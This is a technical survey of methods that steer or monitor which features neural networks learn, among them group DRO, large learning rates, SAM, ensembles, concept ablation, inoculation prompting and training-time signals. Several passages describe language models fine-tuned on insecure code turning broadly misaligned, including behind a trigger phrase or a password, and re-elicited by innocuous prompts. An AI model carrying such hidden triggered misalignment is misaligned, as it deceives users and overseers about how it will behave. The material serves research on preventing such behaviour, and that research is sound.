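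Fine-tuning limits when a behaviour appears more effectively if the data contain a consistent contrast. In one of Betley and colleagues' original experiments, the training code was insecure only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers almost exclusively when the phrase was present, including to questions unrelated to code. The examples without the phrase taught the model when to behave normally, but they did not confine the bad behaviour to programming.

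## Methods that steer or monitor feature formation

Designers can influence which features a network forms and uses by changing the training data, as Betley and colleagues did with their trigger phrase. They can also change the loss, the optimiser, the number of solutions they keep, or the internal representation during training.

| What changes | Example | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
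| Data | Group-balanced sampling | The group of each training example |
| Loss | Group distributionally robust optimisation | The group of each training example |
| Optimiser | Large learning rates, sharpness-aware training | No group labels, but a way to choose the settings |
| Number of solutions | Ensembles, training for diverse features | A way to choose or combine the solutions |
| Internal representation | Concept ablation | A direction that represents the unwanted concept |

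Adversarial training also changes the data, but it needs a set of permitted changes to the inputs instead of group labels. Retraining only the last layer leaves the features below it unchanged.

### Balancing groups

Suppose a shortcut works for 95% of the training examples and fails for the other 5%. The table shows the average loss of three possible networks on each group, and three ways to combine the two losses.

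| Network relies on | Majority loss | Minority loss | Ordinary average | Balanced average | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shortcut | 0.02 | 2.00 | 0.12 | 1.01 | 2.00 |
| Both features | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| The core feature | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

Ordinary training minimises the ordinary average, so it favours the shortcut. Group-balanced sampling draws equally often from both groups, so it favours the network that uses both features. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group,

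$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

and favours the core feature. In practice, it gives each group a weight, multiplies that weight by $e^{\gamma L_g}$ after every step, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. With equal starting weights and $\gamma = 0.5$, the losses of the shortcut network would change the weights to 0.27 for the majority and 0.73 for the minority.

Group DRO can fail when an overparameterised network memorises the minority examples, because every group's training loss is then close to zero. When Sagawa and colleagues introduced the method, they tested it on Waterbirds. Networks trained until they fitted every image reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% with group DRO and 60.0% with ordinary training. With early stopping, the figures were 86.0% and 6.7%.

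Balancing by discarding examples avoids part of this problem but wastes data. On Waterbirds, cutting each of the four groups to 56 images leaves only 224 of the 4,795. Even so, Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found in 2022 that simple balancing did about as well as more complicated methods. Neither balancing nor group DRO helps if the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut, or if nobody has noticed the shortcut and labelled the groups.

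### Tests on new sources

Group methods help less when the new data come from a source absent from training. In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets for training a network on some sources, such as photographs and cartoons, and testing it on another, such as sketches. When they tuned ordinary training as carefully as the specialised methods, which included group DRO, no specialised method beat it by more than about one percentage point on average.

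The later WILDS benchmark (2021), a collection of naturally occurring distribution shifts, also found that specialised methods rarely beat ordinary training on data from new sources. But on its version of the toxic-comment task, where the groups in the test data also appear in training, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56% to 70%. In 2023 Yuzhe Yang and colleagues compared about 20 methods on 12 datasets and found that they helped with shortcuts and unequal class sizes, but not when the test data contained a group missing from training.

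Salaudeen and colleagues warned that shortcuts may still work on data from the new source in benchmarks like DomainBed, so the DomainBed result doesn't show that shortcuts are harmless.

### Large learning rates

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, tested whether raising the learning rate could reduce reliance on shortcuts without using group labels. They trained networks at various constant learning rates, up to the rate at which training diverged or accuracy collapsed. Most of their test sets removed the correlation between shortcut and label.

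In Colored MNIST, the label is a handwritten digit and the shortcut is its colour. In Double MNIST, the shortcut is a brighter digit beside the correct one. Exceptions make up 2.5% of the training data in both. MNIST-CIFAR pairs a digit, which is the shortcut, with a CIFAR-10 photograph that determines the label, and 10% of its training data are exceptions. The table gives ResNet-18's test accuracy in percent, alongside two other methods at their best settings.

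| Dataset | Worst learning rate | Best learning rate | Best weight decay | Best sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 72.3 | 92.2 | 89.7 | 91.0 |
| Double MNIST | 88.1 | 96.4 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 24.3 | 47.5 | 47.1 | 34.1 |

The gains depended on the network. On Double MNIST, ResNet-50's accuracy ranged from 42.0% to 95.7% across learning rates, whereas a fully connected network on a version of MNIST-CIFAR with more exceptions stayed between 35.2% and 35.4%. For a pretrained transformer on the celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy ranged only from 40.9% to 48.2%.

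Large learning rates also made networks easier to compress. Barsbey and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of a network's units and averaged the share of accuracy that remained. For ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST, this average ranged from 26% to 80%. Weight decay gave similar test accuracy on all three datasets in the table, so the argument for large learning rates depends partly on the fact that they also make networks easier to compress.

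Networks usually learn the shortcut first. Under the proposed mechanism, large steps then make the weights and outputs grow quickly, so the network soon becomes very confident, even on the exceptions it gets wrong. Suppose a network follows colour on Colored MNIST, with a margin of $k$ on ordinary examples and $-k$ on exceptions. With the logistic loss, the exceptions supply about 10% of the total loss at $k = 1$ and 95% at $k = 5$. Training then resembles group balancing without group labels. According to Barsbey and colleagues, a network trained with small steps can keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions.

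Test accuracy correlated strongly with the largest share of the loss that exceptions to the shortcut reached during training, which supports the proposed mechanism. But the learning rate changes many things at once, so this correlation doesn't prove the mechanism, and the researchers say they don't yet have a complete explanation. The mechanism also needs exceptions, so it can't help when the shortcut holds for every training example. The researchers chose the best learning rates in the table using test data without the shortcut correlation, which a practitioner may not have. Choosing the largest stable rate avoids the need for such data, but that rate may not be the best.

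### Sharpness-aware training

Sharpness-aware minimisation moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L\!\left(w + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|}\right)$$

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) was designed to find flatter solutions, whose value for generalisation is disputed. In 2024, Jacob Mitchell Springer, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Aditi Raghunathan argued that SAM also helps by holding back features the network has already learned well, which lets others develop. They found that it produced better features on several datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

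The logistic loss shows one way this can happen. An example with a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.047 in the next step. If the temporary move lowers the margin to 1, the weight rises to 0.27, so the example contributes nearly six times as much to learning any feature it contains. Sharpness-aware training can therefore preserve the signal from examples that agree with the shortcut, and in principle it could help even when there are no exceptions to it. Large learning rates, by contrast, are thought to work by strengthening the signal from exceptions.

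Barsbey and colleagues tested an adaptive version, which scales the temporary move to the size of the weights. It did almost as well as large learning rates on both digit datasets but much worse on MNIST-CIFAR, where the core feature was hardest to learn. Like the learning rate, $\rho$ needs tuning, and each step requires two gradients instead of one.

### Keeping several solutions

If training repeatedly produces networks that rely on the same shortcut, a designer can train several networks and hope that some use other features. Averaging their predictions in an ensemble cancels errors that differ between networks, but if all of them rely on the background, the average will too.

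*On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Hao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) analyses errors that cancel when models are averaged. Its model has random hidden units and fits noisy data exactly, as in benign overfitting. On ordinary test data the extra error vanishes as the training set grows, but when the inputs shift, some of it remains. Adding hidden units or averaging independently trained models reduces this remaining error. The theorem assumes that the shift is independent of the original input and that the true rule stays the same, so it doesn't cover a shortcut shared by every model.

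Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tried to make each new network learn something different. The first test used Shah and colleagues' images of a digit above a vehicle, on which networks normally use only the digit. After training a network, Yunis recorded the three strongest input directions of each weight matrix. The next network started afresh but could not use those directions. If $V$ has the forbidden directions as its columns, each gradient $G$ becomes

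$$G(I - VV^\top)$$

For example, if $(1, 0)$ is forbidden, a gradient of $(3, 2)$ becomes $(0, 2)$. At first, swapping the vehicles for those of the other class made almost no difference, but after many rounds it produced error rates above 70%. The method needed no group labels and no exceptions. However, the later networks also made more errors on ordinary test images because they could no longer use the easier feature.

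The method did not work at a larger scale, when Yunis trained ResNet-18 networks on small ImageNet images and then fitted a linear classifier to their combined features on CIFAR-100.

| Networks | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One network four times as wide | 25.1% |
| Ensemble with different random starts | 29.8% |
| Ensemble with forbidden directions | 30.4% |
| Ensemble with a penalty on similar representations | 35.7% |

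Forbidding weight directions probably failed because a network can store the same information in a rearranged form. The penalty in the last row is instead high when the networks treat the same pairs of images in a batch as similar, so each new network has to organise the images differently.

None of these methods clearly helped in language modelling. Yunis trained small models on children's stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. An ordinary ensemble beat one larger model, but neither the similarity penalty nor several ways of rewarding different predictions produced a significant further gain. The penalty made the models' representations differ, but their predictions stayed much the same. Rewarding different predictions can also reward errors, because a model can disagree with the others by being wrong.

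### Choosing without data from the new conditions

If two networks both fit every training example, the training data can't show which will work in new conditions. For example, one network might use the shape of the bird and the other might use the background.

Even a few labelled examples from the new conditions can show which network is better there, if someone picks images on which the two networks disagree. With two classes, exactly one network is right on each of these images. If the better network is right on 90% of them, a majority of five labels identifies it about 99% of the time. In 2022 Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn introduced a method that uses unlabelled data from the new conditions to train classifiers that disagree, then uses a few labels to choose among them.

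Without any such data, choosing a network or its settings requires an assumption. A designer who knows that the background should not matter can change it and keep the network whose answers stay the same. A designer can also hold out one training source at a time and choose the network or settings that do best on it, which works if the next shift resembles the differences between existing sources. Someone who can't justify either assumption can let the system withhold an answer when the networks disagree, but this misses errors that the networks share. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method for new sources is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings.

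### Changing what fine-tuning teaches

With language models, people often know which behaviour they want to prevent. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes a direction associated with that behaviour from the model's activations. For an activation $h$ and a direction $v$ of length 1, it uses

$$h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

throughout fine-tuning. The model can't lower its training loss by strengthening the component along $v$, so it has to fit the data in another way. The ablation is switched off afterwards. In tests that included emergent misalignment, the method cut misaligned answers by about a factor of ten without harming performance on the training task. It does require someone to find and interpret the right directions. It would fail if another direction could produce the same behaviour, and it could damage the intended skill if that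 skill relied on $v$.

Inoculation prompting instead changes the training data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) gave each training example an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then removed the instruction after training. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the model answered in English and often in capitals.

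They argue that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. For example, a Spanish word with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, but if the instruction raises that probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. This resembles gradient starvation, except that the designer deliberately supplies the easy feature and later removes it.

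The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset. A similar-looking instruction that did not mention any flaw in the code had no such effect, so the meaning of the prompt matters. Inoculation can also impair learning of the intended task. GPT-4.1 learned capitalisation less well when inoculated against Spanish, although the smaller Qwen2.5-7B showed no such loss.

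A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, reports that the method also reduced cheating on tasks, flattery and reliance on spurious correlations. Prompts that drew out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training tended to work better. This limits the method in practice, because a model may refuse to show the behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts meant to produce bad advice often failed to do so, and that a prompt to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

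An inoculated model may also still show the unwanted behaviour under some prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 models that had been inoculated while training on insecure code. These models gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a direct, honest assistant", while the original model and models trained on secure code did not. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour when it produces internal activations similar to those of the inoculation prompt, and that this similarity was a better predictor than similarity in wording. A low rate of misalignment under one standard prompt is therefore weak evidence that training has removed the behaviour.

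One response is to show the model more clearly when it should not produce the behaviour. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) inoculates only part of the data and reports that a narrower range of prompts then triggers the behaviour. In one version, examples with the unwanted trait contain a correct password, while clean examples contain incorrect ones. The method requires knowing which examples are clean.

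### Monitoring training

If designers could see a harmful feature forming, they could stop training or change the data. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets* (Jithendrakumar, 2026) used 75 fine-tuning runs to test a signal that takes little compute. The signal is based on how well a layer separates the classes, measured as the variation between classes divided by the total variation. A transition occurs when this ratio changes, in any monitored layer, by more than 5% of its starting value between two checks. Networks with more transitions tended to have lower test accuracy.

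| Test data | Runs | Correlation with accuracy | After removing differences between architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | −0.84 | +0.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15 | −0.87 | −0.26 |
| TinyImageNet | 15 | −0.45 | −0.11 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 15 | −0.19 | −0.24 |

None of the correlations in the last column is statistically significant. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 averaged 0.7 transitions and 85.5% accuracy, while ResNet-101 averaged 8.7 transitions and 74.0%. The count therefore mostly distinguished the architectures, and on CIFAR-10 depth predicted accuracy better than the count did. On CIFAR-100, the count remained significant when the analysis included depth as a single number, but this assumes that depth has a linear effect. The count also has a narrow range, because checking every five epochs allows at most about ten transitions in a 50-epoch run.

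The local learning coefficient, which measures how much the weights can vary around a solution without the loss rising much, has a stronger theoretical basis. It tracked the onset of generalisation in Cullen and colleagues' experiments. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues found that changes in the coefficient also separated the periods in which a small language model learned common word pairs, longer phrases and then patterns repeated within a text. But estimating the coefficient requires sampling many nearby weight settings, which takes far more computation than measuring class separation on 1,000 images.

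Neither signal can prove that a network relies on the core feature. Suppose the core value $x_c$ and the shortcut value $x_s$ are equal in every training example, and the output is $a x_c + b x_s$. The training loss then depends only on $a + b$. Networks with weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ therefore separate the training classes equally well and have the same local learning coefficient. If the shortcut reverses, the first network still classifies every example correctly, while the second gets every one wrong. Telling them apart requires testing them on inputs where the two features differ.
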